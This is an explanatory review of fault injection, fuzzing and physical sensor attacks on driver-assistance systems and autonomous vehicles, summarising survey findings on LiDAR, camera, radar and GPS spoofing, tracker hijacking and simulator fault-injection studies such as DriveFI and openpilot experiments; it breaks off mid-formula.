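# Fault injection, fuzzing and physical attacks on the sensors of driver-assistance systems and autonomous vehicles

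## How an automated car senses and acts, and where an attacker can interfere

Fault injection, fuzzing and sensor attacks are ways of giving an automated car wrong information and watching how it drives. Engineers use them to find weaknesses before a car reaches the road, and security researchers use them to learn how much harm an attacker could do. The cars range from family cars that keep their lane and distance while a human supervises to driverless taxis, and the same false reading can have quite different consequences in the two.

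### Who watches the road

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) helps a human who is still driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car in front, lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and automatic emergency braking brakes when a crash is close. An autonomous vehicle drives itself without human supervision, at least in some conditions.

The engineering body SAE International divides this range into six levels, from 0 to 5. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sums up levels 0 to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". A level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must still pay full attention. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At level 4 the occupants are passengers, but the car drives itself only within a limited service area. A level 5 car would drive on any road in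 any conditions. According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

The driver of a level 2 car makes an attack harder, because a false reading has to cause harm before the driver notices and corrects it, or while the driver is distracted. This offers less protection against sudden hard braking on a motorway, since most people take more than a second to react. A level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, so its own checks have to catch the error. It also tends to carry more kinds of sensor, so it isn't obvious whether a level 2 or level 4 car is easier to attack.

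### One lorry, from sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a lorry 45 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 20 m/s. The car is the *ego vehicle*, the vehicle whose driving system is under test or attack. The software that turns its sensor data into braking commands is the *driving stack*.

The computer-security survey *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022; the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge") describes such a stack with three quantities. The raw sensor data at a given moment are *z*. The software uses *z* to estimate the state *x*, which covers the vehicle's speed and position as well as its surroundings, such as lanes, pedestrians and obstacles. It then uses *x* to compute the control output *u*, the commands to steering, throttle and brakes.

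The lorry appears in *z* as a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser echoes. In the perception stage, a detector, usually a neural network, turns these into a box with a label and a confidence score. A box from a single frame gives the lorry's position but not its speed, and it is not yet linked to the box from the previous frame.

Tracking makes that connection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design in which each tracked object has a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. The filter predicts where the lorry's box should be in the next frame, the tracker looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction, and the filter uses that box to correct its estimate. After a few frames, *x* contains the lorry and its estimated velocity.

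Prediction uses that velocity to calculate that the lorry will be 20 metres further on in one second. Planning compares the lorry's future path with the ego vehicle's, finds that the gap will close, and picks a slower speed or another lane. This short-term decision is part of a longer plan, the route to the destination. Control then converts the chosen speed into a braking command, which is part of *u*.

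Braking changes what the sensors measure next, so the chain is a loop. A recording of a drive can show whether a detector would have missed the lorry, but not whether the car would have recovered half a second later. To test recovery, researchers need a real vehicle or a *closed-loop simulation*, in which the vehicle's actions change its next sensor data.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, point out that each module relies on the correctness of the one before it. The planner works from *x* and does not normally check the pixels to confirm that the lorry is there. Some stages, especially tracking, filter errors, but the planner uses any error that gets past them as it would use correct data.

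Some driving systems use a single neural network instead of this chain of modules to go from sensor data to control. Xu and colleagues (2022) left these "end-to-end" systems out of their survey as not ready for commercial use, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) also left them out of *SoK*. Findings about trackers and planners may carry over poorly to a system that has no separate tracker or planner.

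### What each sensor measures

Cameras are cheap and record enough detail for software to read a sign or detect a brake light, but the image is flat, so the software has to infer distance. They work badly in poor light.

LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to a surface is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. Thousands of echoes make a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points that traces the surfaces around the car. Because the receiver relies on returning light, an attacker can interfere with it using a well-timed laser.

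Automotive radar sends radio waves whose frequency sweeps up or down. The sensor mixes the outgoing wave with its echo to measure an object's range and, from the Doppler shift, how fast it is approaching. Radar works in fog and rain, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's or LiDAR's.

In satellite positioning systems such as GPS, each satellite sends radio messages that give its position and the time of sending. A receiver uses the arrival times of messages from several satellites to calculate its distance from each one, and from those distances its own location. Xu and colleagues note that GPS signals lack authentication and that a stronger forged signal can make a receiver follow it instead of the real one.

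An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. A car can add up these measurements to estimate its movement through a tunnel, where satellite signals are blocked, but small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts. Software therefore combines inertial and satellite data to estimate the car's position. Combining data from different sensors is called *sensor fusion*, and it also includes combining camera, LiDAR and radar data about obstacles.

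### The wiring between the computers

The braking command must then reach the brakes. A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. Most safety-critical traffic between them runs over the CAN bus (controller area network), a shared pair of wires that the German supplier Bosch began developing in 1983. Each message starts with an identifier that indicates its type. Every unit on the bus receives every message and picks out those it needs. If two units transmit at the same time, the message with the higher priority goes first.

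The basic protocol cannot verify who sent a message. Any unit can transmit under another's identifier, according to *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025), and the diagnostic port, entertainment system and wireless unit give attackers more ways into the network. Many manufacturers put gateways between the outward-facing parts of the network and the parts that control braking and steering, so an attacker who compromises the radio does not automatically control the brakes.

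Serag (2025) argues in *SoK* that CAN, often blamed for this because of its age, is easier to secure than its reputation suggests, and that three newer in-vehicle networks share most of the root causes of its insecurity. On that view, replacing CAN with one of them would not remove the problem.

### Four ways to supply wrong information

*Fault injection* means deliberately corrupting a value, message or component to see how the system responds, or to cause harm. Engineers were doing this in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards. For the car behind the lorry, a tester might overwrite the distance in *x* so that 45 metres becomes 90. Each experiment combines a type of fault with a place and time to inject it. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so much of the skill lies in choosing which faults to inject.

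*Fuzzing* automates the choice of test inputs. A program generates many altered inputs and runs them. In the form most useful for cars, it keeps the inputs that bring the system closer to failure and alters them again. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which random input crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix programs that the students tested. The students' *test oracle*, the rule for deciding that something has gone wrong, was that the program crashed or hung. A driving stack can steer into a lorry without any software error, so fuzzing a car needs an oracle that detects driving failures, such as a collision, a crossed lane line or a gap that is too short.

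*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal that it treats as real, such as laser pulses that a LiDAR mistakes for echoes. A *physical adversarial example* is a real pattern or object designed to make a perception model err. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a printed patch that hid a car from a widely used object detector when researchers stuck it to the bonnet. Such a pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, so it is much harder to make than an attack that alters the pixels of a stored image.

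Spoofing and physical adversarial examples go wrong at different points. A spoofed LiDAR puts false data into *z*. A camera looking at a printed patch works perfectly well: *z* is an accurate picture of a patch, and the error appears only when the model turns it into *x*. A better camera might not help at all in the second case. (Light that someone projects onto a road or a sign sits awkwardly between the two.)

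Both testers and attackers can use all of these. In the earlier example of the overwritten distance, a tester wants to know whether another part of the car, perhaps the emergency braking radar, catches the error, and can repeat the run a thousand times with the fault at different moments. An attacker needs only one moment when nothing catches it, and the tester's results are in effect a list of such moments. But the tester can set the value to 90 directly, while an attacker has to find a way to change it. A fault-injection experiment can therefore show that a wrong distance would cause a crash without showing whether an outsider could produce that distance.

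Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe a gap between what an attacker can do in the world and what has to change inside the software, and a second gap between an error in one component and a change in how the whole vehicle drives. An experiment that measures only a component's error gives a *component-level* result, while one that measures the vehicle's driving gives a *system-level* result.

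### What an attacker can reach, know and want

An *attacker model* describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. A report that an attack succeeded means very little without one.

Attackers differ most in their access to the car. An attacker who can run code inside the car or send messages on its internal network can alter *z*, *x* or *u* directly. This is the most powerful position, but the attacker must break in first. In a variant that happens earlier in the car's life, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

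Xu and colleagues instead assume an outside attacker who cannot touch the vehicle's software or settings and can only change its environment or interfere with its sensors. From the roadside or another car, the attacker might direct laser light at a LiDAR or camera, radio waves at a radar or satellite receiver, or sound at an inertial sensor. The attacker needs the equipment and must aim it from fairly close by, often at a moving target.

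Attacks that use objects on the road need less equipment at the moment of attack. An attacker can print a pattern, build an odd shape, or put an ordinary object in an awkward place. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) considers ordinary objects, namely cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, as well as vehicles and pedestrians that follow the traffic rules but whose position makes the planner brake or wait unnecessarily. In these cases *z* and *x* can both be right. The car correctly detects the bicycle, and the weakness is in how the planner responds. Such an attack is also hard to prove, since nobody has done anything visibly wrong.

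Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about the target system. A *white-box* attacker knows it fully, including the neural network's internal numbers and the sensor's parameters. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of this. In the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed, grey-box attackers usually lacked the network's internals, though some attacks still needed its confidence scores. A *black-box* attacker has access only to inputs and outputs, and may design a pattern against their own model in the hope that it also works on the target. White-box experiments help show how severe an attack could be. They are weaker evidence about a commercial car whose software is secret, although an attacker who can buy the same model of car and practise on it knows more than the black-box label implies.

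An attacker's most obvious goal is a crash. The attacker may create a *phantom object*, so that the car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind hits it, or cause *object removal*, so that the car fails to brake for something real. Shen and colleagues list other goals: making a car run a red light, leaving it stuck in the road and blocking traffic, or learning where a passenger has been. Small, steady shifts in the position a vehicle calculates from satellite signals can take it to the wrong destination without any alarming manoeuvre on the way.

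### Why the length of an error matters

Two measures of closeness recur in this research. *Time headway* is the time between the rear of the leading vehicle passing a point on the road and the front of the following vehicle reaching it. *Time to collision*, which Hayward introduced in 1971, is the time until two vehicles meet if both keep their present speed and course. For a car behind a lorry, with gap *d*, the following car's speed *v*F and the lorry's speed *v*L:

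time headway = *d* / *v*F = 45 / 30 = 1.5 s

time to collision = *d* / (*v*F − *v*L) = 45 / (30 − 20) = 4.5 s

*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) uses the inverses of these measures, so that a larger number means more danger. If the lorry speeds up to 30 m/s, the headway is still 1.5 s, but the time to collision is no longer defined because the gap has stopped shrinking. Headway alone cannot distinguish a driver who habitually follows closely from one who is about to crash, and *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) reports that headway correlates only weakly with crashes.

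Suppose an attack hides the lorry, so the car starts braking late. The last column gives the steady deceleration the car then needs to avoid hitting the lorry, calculated as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.

| Delay before braking | Gap left | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 m | 4.5 s | 1.1 m/s² |
| One frame at 30 frames a second | 44.7 m | 4.47 s | 1.1 m/s² |
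| 1 second | 35 m | 3.5 s | 1.4 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 25 m | 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

Losing one frame makes no practical difference here. Losing one second of data makes some, and after four seconds the car needs about as much grip as tyres have on a dry road. These figures depend heavily on the situation, though. If the lorry is standing still, the headway is the same 1.5 s, but the time to collision is also 1.5 s. The car then needs to brake at 10 m/s² from the start, so it cannot stop in time if it loses a second of data.

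Tracking is another reason brief errors tend to fade. In the configuration that Jia and colleagues examined in 2019, which ran at 30 frames a second, the tracker starts a track only after detecting an object for 6 frames and drops a track only after 60 frames without a match. A phantom object that appears for one frame is therefore never tracked, and a lorry that goes undetected for one frame stays in *x* because the filter carries it forward at its last known velocity.

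An attacker who fools only the detector has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames to make the car lose a lorry it is already tracking. Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate above 98% per frame. If each frame were independent, a 98% rate would produce 60 successes in a row about 30% of the time, and a 90% rate would do so less than once in 500 attempts. Neighbouring frames look alike and the detector tends to fail on them together, so the attacker's real odds are probably better. Keeping a new object from being tracked at all should be easier, since the attacker only has to interrupt the first run of detections.

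Zhang and colleagues trace two ways a spoofed lead vehicle can make an automated car brake. In the first, the attacker places false LiDAR points so close to the car that it brakes at once, but spoofing an object within about five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. In the second, the attacker spoofs a moving vehicle further away and sustains it over many frames. The tracker assigns it a velocity, the prediction module projects it into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict. They judge the second attack more feasible, provided that the car gives LiDAR data more weight than camera data when it combines them.

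Jia and colleagues found an important exception to the rule that short errors fade: an attacker can use the tracker's own error correction to prolong them. Their attack erases the box around a vehicle and adds a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same vehicle. The filter then estimates a sideways velocity and moves the track away, so the true box no longer matches when it returns. The stray track can survive for up to 60 frames, making a parked car appear to be cutting in for two seconds, while the real vehicle needs 6 frames to get a new track.

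On 20 video clips from a public driving dataset, hijacking the tracker took two to three frames on average and sometimes only one. With three consecutive frames under attack, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that fooled only the detector. The experiment altered recorded video and did not test a car's response, so it is a component-level result. *ControlLoc* (2024) has since carried out this kind of hijacking in the physical world, without assuming knowledge of the tracking algorithm.

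## What surveys of attacks on robotic vehicles have found

Jia and colleagues' attack on the tracker belongs to a field that developed within a few years. When Shen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, 85% of the papers they collected had appeared after 2019. Several other groups have surveyed it, some covering only cars and others covering *robotic vehicles*, a class that includes self-driving cars, ground robots and drones because they all sense, plan and act in much the same way.

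### How the surveys chose their papers

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe their filtering in the most detail. They searched three databases for papers that combined words for autonomy, vehicles and attacks, and got 9,748 results. They cut these to 1,125 by keeping only suitable journals and conferences, then to 30 by reading titles and abstracts. Following citations raised the number to 50. They read these in full and kept the 21 that reported attacks on deep-learning models that had made a whole vehicle misbehave, which excluded attacks tested only on recorded images.

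The other surveys set a lower bar:

| Survey | Papers | What it collected | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 71 | False signals to six kinds of sensor on cars, drones and warehouse-type vehicles | Jamming, in-vehicle networks, end-to-end driving |
| Shen and colleagues | 53, mainly 2017–2021 | Attacks on the AI components of self-driving cars, and defences | Altered images that nobody had shown to be feasible on a road |
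| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21, from 2017 to January 2024 | Attacks that caused a failure of the whole vehicle | Tests on datasets alone, attacks on network functions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 121, from 2015–2025 | Sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, and defences | End-to-end driving, attacks on networks of connected vehicles |
| Khan and colleagues | 48, from 2019–2025 | Attacks on the perception of road vehicles | Drones and other robots |

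These totals cannot be added together because the surveys cover many of the same papers. At least four of the five surveys include a 2021 attack that used a specially shaped traffic cone to deceive both camera and LiDAR.

### Seven paths from a false reading to a wrong action

Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the route an error takes through the vehicle. They divide the estimated state *x* into the state of the vehicle itself (its motion and position) and the state of its surroundings. They also divide planning into long-term planning, such as choosing a route, and choosing the next manoeuvre. This gives five paths that run through the software once and two that run through it twice.

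| Path | What the attacker corrupts | Where the error goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own motion | Straight to control | False inertial data brings down a drone |
| 2 | Own position | Next manoeuvre | A drone lands because it believes it is in a no-fly zone |
| 3 | Own position | Long-term plan, then manoeuvres | A car drives to the wrong destination |
| 4 | Surroundings | Next manoeuvre | A car brakes for a phantom obstacle |
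| 5 | Surroundings | Long-term plan, then manoeuvres | A hidden voice command sets a new destination |
| 6 | Own motion, then surroundings | Path 1, then path 4 | A blurred camera image leads to a misread object |
| 7 | Own position, then surroundings | Path 2, then path 4 | A car obeys the wrong traffic light |

In Path 3, small, steady shifts in the position a car calculates from satellite signals can take it to the wrong destination. The navigation software plans a new route from the false position. If the attacker chooses the shifts well, the false route matches the shape of the real roads around the car, so an instruction to turn left comes where there is a left turn. The planner and the controls then carry out each instruction correctly.

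Path 6 goes round the loop twice. Some cameras use an inertial sensor to steady the image. Sound at the right frequency can make parts inside that sensor vibrate, so it registers movement that isn't happening. The stabiliser compensates for this movement and blurs an otherwise sharp picture. In the second round, the detector works on the blurred picture and misses an object, mislabels it or finds one that doesn't exist, and the planner acts on the result. Xu and colleagues found only three papers on two-round attacks, and they suspect the complexity deters researchers.

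They then looked for attacks that nobody had tried by mapping 12 software functions, such as object tracking, speech recognition and route planning, in more detail and tracing 44 paths from a sensor to the controls. Combining these paths with the known ways of deceiving each sensor gave 103 possible attack vectors. Researchers had already carried out 26 of them, which left 77 untried.

Those 77 are best read as hypotheses. Xu and colleagues judged 41 of them feasible by reasoning from existing attacks. If a laser can add certain points to a LiDAR's point cloud, for example, a well-placed object can probably add them too. For the remaining 36 they developed two methods, and tried one on recorded LiDAR data and the other in a mapping program. They illustrated each method with an example and gave no success rate. Some of the 77 also target designs that hardly exist. The list includes GPS attacks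 on a vehicle's estimate of its own speed, though vehicles rarely use GPS as the main sensor for that. But the list did identify real gaps in the research. In 2022 Xu and colleagues knew of no one who had used LiDAR spoofing to mislead a vehicle about its position, and Zhang and colleagues list several such attacks from 2024 and 2025.

### A graph of how errors spread

The seven paths show where an error can go, but not how exact or lasting it must be to get there. Many attacks fail because the errors they cause aren't exact or lasting enough. Zhang and colleagues try to capture these requirements in what they call a System Error Propagation Graph.

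The graph has three kinds of node: an attack, such as LiDAR spoofing; an error inside the software, such as a false detection; and a physical consequence, such as hard braking. Arrows called transitions link the nodes, and each transition has a condition that must hold before the error can pass to the next node. A transition can start from several nodes, so the graph can represent an attack that needs both a camera error and a LiDAR error.

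Each node has six attributes, and three of them decide most cases:

- *Precision* is how exactly the attacker controls the error. It is low if the error is uncontrolled, medium if the attacker can aim it but with considerable uncertainty, and high if control is reliable.
- *Continuity* is how steadily the error persists. Low means a single frame, medium means several frames without consistent success, and high means every frame.
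- *Distance* is how far from the victim vehicle the error appears. An object must seem close, or be about to become close, before a planner brakes hard for it.

The other three attributes are the size of the error, whether the victim is moving, and whether the error changes over time.

By default an error passes its attributes on to the next one. Some stages change them. For the two spoofed lead vehicles described earlier, the stages compare as follows:

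| Stage | Phantom vehicle close to the car | Moving phantom vehicle further away |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR spoofing | Must place convincing points within about 5 m | Can work at medium distance, but over many frames |
| Detection and fusion | False object gets through if LiDAR outweighs the camera | The same |
| Tracking | Not needed | Needs medium continuity, and can raise it to high |
| Prediction | Not needed | Needs high continuity, and can turn a medium distance into a close one |
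| Planning | Brakes hard for the object | Brakes hard for the predicted conflict |

The close phantom usually fails in the first row, because nearby objects return dense clusters of points that are hard to imitate.

Zhang and colleagues also used the graph to propose 12 attacks that researchers had barely explored, and tried three of them on recorded driving data. In one, they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker handles cars and motorcycles separately, so it started a new track and, after half a second, dropped the old one along with the car's history. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car was missing from the forecast even though the detector still had an object in the right place. This attack takes less precision than hiding the car altogether.

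Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated each aspect correct or largely correct. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. This is a serious limitation because a graph with grades such as "medium" can show where an attack is likely to fail, but not its chance of success.

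### What 90% success per frame amounts to

One of the rules for drawing the graph caps continuity at medium if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. Even 90% is less reliable than it sounds. Suppose an attack has to work in six frames in a row, which is a fifth of a second at 30 frames a second. If each frame is independent of the others, the chance is:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Neighbouring frames, though, tend to succeed or fail together because the light and the angle barely change between them, as with the 60-frame attack on the tracker. If each success makes the next one 95% likely, the chance of succeeding on all six frames is 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%. If all six frames succeed or fail together, it is 90%. A per-frame rate of 90% can therefore describe either an attack that works throughout nine drives out of ten or one that fails on some frames of every drive.

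Tracking changes the sum again. If the tracker can bridge one missed frame, a phantom object needs to appear in only five of the six. With independent frames, the chance of that is:

0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

In the graph, tracking can therefore raise continuity from medium to high. The same smoothing hinders an attacker who wants to hide a real object, so Zhang and colleagues treat high continuity as a requirement for object removal. They also cite earlier work on attacks against trajectory prediction, in which sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

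### Errors in a component and changes in driving

Per-frame success rates and errors in position or steering angle are component-level results. Shen and colleagues count an evaluation as system-level only if the full driving stack runs in a closed loop, in a real vehicle or a simulation.

System-level evaluation was unusual in 2022. Shen and colleagues tabulated 54 attacks and 9 defences, counting some papers more than once. Only 16 of these 63 entries, or 25%, included a system-level evaluation, while the rest included only component-level tests. Among entries on camera-based object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, security researchers who worked on drones or speech recognition almost always tested the whole system.

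Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform to compare component-level and system-level results, and used it to run attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. In common driving scenarios, the two kinds of results often contradicted each other. This could happen, for example, if an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in nine frames out of ten. At 30 frames a second, the car would still detect the sign about six times during a two-second approach, and one detection might be enough to make it stop.

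Joining a detector, a tracker and a predictor doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues compared such research pipelines with Apollo, an open-source driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu. Several researchers had attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. It may also skip prediction for an object moving too slowly. One published attack depends on making a car predict that a parked vehicle will pull out, but Apollo would make no prediction for a parked vehicle.

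A failed attack can mislead in the same way, because it may only need a better design to work at system level. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is among the 21 that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues selected, found that existing attacks for hiding objects did not affect how the whole vehicle drove. The attacks' designers had ignored physical facts such as how hard the car can brake and where its sensors sit. When Wang and colleagues took these into account, the success rate rose by about 70%.

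### The remedy that few have tested

Most of the published attacks target a single sensor, and the usual objection is that a real car has several. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their collection, and researchers had evaluated only 4 of them under sensor fusion. The published experiments don't show whether the other 55 would work on a car that combines sensors.

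Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 48 studies they reviewed. Forty-one involve attacks on the input level, where raw sensor data enters the software. Seven involve attacks on the processing that follows, and six on the fusion stage, with some studies counted in more than one group. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests.

Khan and colleagues also report that 16 of the 48 papers propose defences for several sensors, but they describe this group inconsistently. In one place, they say these defences are explicitly designed for multi-sensor threats. Elsewhere, the same count covers papers that attack one sensor and then simply recommend fusion as a possible answer, often without testing it. They also put the share of studies with no defence, or only a narrow one, at about 75%, whereas 16 out of 48 would leave 67%. The safest conclusion is that about a third of the papers point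 to fusion as a defence and few of them show that it works. Together with Zhang and colleagues' 4 out of 59, this means that researchers have often recommended fusion but seldom tested their own attacks against it.

### What the surveys leave out

Xu and colleagues exclude attacks on in-vehicle networks because these do not directly target a sensor. Zhang and colleagues cover only attacks on the sensors of a single vehicle, which also excludes forged CAN messages. Both also leave out end-to-end driving models. Xu and colleagues do so because these models were not ready for commercial use, but that claim was already debatable in 2022. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list Openpilot as an end-to-end system, and Shen and colleagues named it in 2022 among the driver-assistance systems available for consumer cars.

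Two of the surveys come close to a common scheme for classifying digital and physical attacks. Shen and colleagues divide attacks into a physical layer, which covers patterns, objects and interference with sensors, and a cyber layer, which covers attacks that require access to the software or its development. The cyber layer, which accounted for only 6 of the 54 attacks, includes tampering with training data and altering messages between parts of the driving stack.

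Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe every attack under the same 12 headings, including what the attacker must be able to do, which model fails, and what the vehicle then does. The 21 papers they review cover malware that alters a car's perception of other vehicles, lasers aimed at a LiDAR, and printed patches on the road. One is a fault-injection study in which Piazzesi and colleagues corrupted the internal values of a driving model in a simulator. The shared headings let readers compare different methods by their outcome, since a corrupted neural network and an altered billboard can both send a car off the road.

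Even this scheme leaves out attacks on network functions. Fuzzing is also hard to place in surveys of attacks because it is mostly a tool for testers. Zhang and colleagues mention it under defences, as a way to find faults in control software. None of the five surveys classifies network fault injection, sensor fuzzing and physical adversarial examples together, so their counts cannot show which most often leads to a crash.

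### What a count of papers can measure

Of the work on perception that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, 60% concerned cameras, and two thirds of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the target. Cost probably explains some of the interest in cameras. According to Xu and colleagues, a printed sticker costs less than $100, while a radar spoofer can cost more than $10,000. Shen and colleagues found no studies of attacks on prediction or planning, but by 2025 Zhang and colleagues listed six.

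The counts are less certain than they appear because they depend on people's judgments about what belongs in each category. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues filled in a table of 228 cells, with at least two people judging each paper. They had major disagreements over about 20 cells and minor ones over about 80 before reaching a consensus.

Risk on the road depends on how often people try an attack, how often it works on the cars in use, and how much harm follows. A survey of papers contains no figures for attempts or for distance driven. It offers some evidence on whether attacks work, but mostly for the systems that researchers could obtain, and failed attacks are less likely to be published. The share of studies that start at the input level (41 of 48, or 85%) therefore doesn't measure how much of the danger lies there. An attacker needs only one method, and a single reliable attack on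 a widely sold car could matter more than dozens of patches that deceive a detector no manufacturer uses.

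## Fault injection in driving simulators

A tester can find out whether a wrong value inside a car would lead to a crash by injecting the value in a simulator and letting the simulated car drive on.

### How a campaign works

A fault-injection campaign begins with a scenario, such as the car following the lorry at 30 m/s. The tester first runs the scenario several times with no fault. These *golden runs* show what normal driving looks like. For each faulty run, the tester then chooses:

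- the location, which might be a camera image, the lorry's estimated distance, a number inside a neural network or the braking command
- the type of fault, such as a stuck value (the distance stays at 45 metres while the gap closes), random noise, a delay, a lost frame, or a *bit flip*, in which one binary digit in the computer's memory changes
- the moment at which the fault starts
- how long it lasts, from a single frame to the rest of the run.

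After the closed-loop simulation, the tester compares the run with the golden runs and classifies the outcome.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) provides a useful scheme for this last step. If every monitored value stays within the range of the golden runs, the software has masked the fault. If the software crashes or hangs, the error is serious but easy to detect. Otherwise, a value has changed silently, and the error may fade or alter the steering, throttle or brake commands. Altered commands may breach a safety limit, and some breaches end in an accident.

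Ideally, the faulty run and the golden (fault-free) run differ only in the fault, so any difference in outcome can be attributed to it. In practice, a simulator made of several programs that exchange messages never runs exactly the same way twice. Kayotee therefore has a module that synchronizes the programs, and it counts a value as wrong only if it falls outside the normal spread of the golden runs. With too few golden runs, a tester can mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a fault.

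### Early tools and a study of openpilot

AVFI, from 2018, was among the first fault-injection tools for self-driving cars. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) connected the tool to CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and to a neural network that drove using one forward-facing camera. AVFI could corrupt sensor data, imitate hardware faults, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the network's internal numbers. Its measures included the share of trips completed in time, traffic violations per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation.

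The published results were preliminary. Violations rose significantly when the network's commands reached the car late, but the delays were as long as 30 frames, or two seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so results from the longest delays are little help in predicting the effect of the fraction-of-a-second delays that an overloaded computer might cause. Kayotee went further by flipping bits in the processors that ran Nvidia's driving software. That software was proprietary, and Jha and colleagues published no numerical results from it.

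Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, reported detailed hazard rates for openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. They simulated a car that starts at 60 mph behind a vehicle that drives slowly, changes speed or stops. They corrupted the radar, the camera, and the speed and steering-angle sensors, and counted three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping for no reason, and leaving the lane.

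The study compared two ways of choosing when to inject a fault. Guided injection used a hazard analysis listing the situations in which a control action becomes dangerous. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the headway is already short and the gap is closing, so the fault started when that situation arose. Random injection started the fault at an arbitrary time.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
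| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per fault that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per run | 23.3% | 29.0% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guided injection covers hazards better than random injection, and the fourth row supports this. The last row, calculated from their counts, favors random injection. In a third of the guided runs, the dangerous situation never arose, so no fault was injected. Guided faults also stopped when the situation passed, while random faults continued to the end of the run. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of good timing.

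The study is more convincing on how errors spread. Corrupting the lane positions that the vision software sent to the steering caused a hazard in 539 of 540 cases. Corrupting the camera's estimate of the distance ahead caused no hazards in 557 cases, because openpilot's cruise control relied mainly on radar at the time. For the same reason, a correct camera estimate didn't prevent a collision when the radar was wrong, so having a second distance sensor gave the car little protection.

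In the guided runs, 30.5% of hazards occurred without any alert to the driver. When there was an alert, it preceded the hazard by an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the 1.8 seconds the study used as an average reaction time. No drivers took part, so the study did not measure how many would have reacted in the time available.

The weather results need more caution because they may not apply to openpilot. Simulated rain led to a hazard in 130 of 140 cases and fog in none of 139. Openpilot's vision software was not open source at the time, so Rubaiyat and colleagues wrote a simple lane detector to replace it and gave it recorded images, which they shifted sideways to imitate steering. The difference between rain and fog reflects their detector and how they simulated rain.

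### Why random faults rarely cause a crash

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a tool called DriveFI to carry out 5,000 random injections over several weeks on two driving stacks, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They found no hazards, which they defined as the car coming within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or straying 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

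The random experiments included 2,400 runs that flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations. In 1.9% of these runs, the fault altered the driving commands, and the car recovered every time. In another 7.35%, the software crashed or hung. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle those cases, but the experiments did not include a backup takeover, so the "no hazards" result depends partly on an untested assumption.

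They give three reasons why the remaining faults had so little effect. Production software recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. Tracking filters and the final controller smooth out sudden changes, and most of the time the car has room to spare.

Fault duration probably explains most of the contrast with openpilot, where 29% of random runs ended in a hazard. The openpilot faults lasted until the end of the run, while DriveFI's single faults lasted for one instruction or one frame. Longer faults could also defeat the systems DriveFI tested. In one experiment, full throttle for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds, left the car too little time to stop. In another run of the same length, the car later braked harder and recovered.

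### The safety margin

To find the moments when one brief fault is enough, DriveFI uses a quantity called the *safety potential*:

δ = *d*safe − *d*stop

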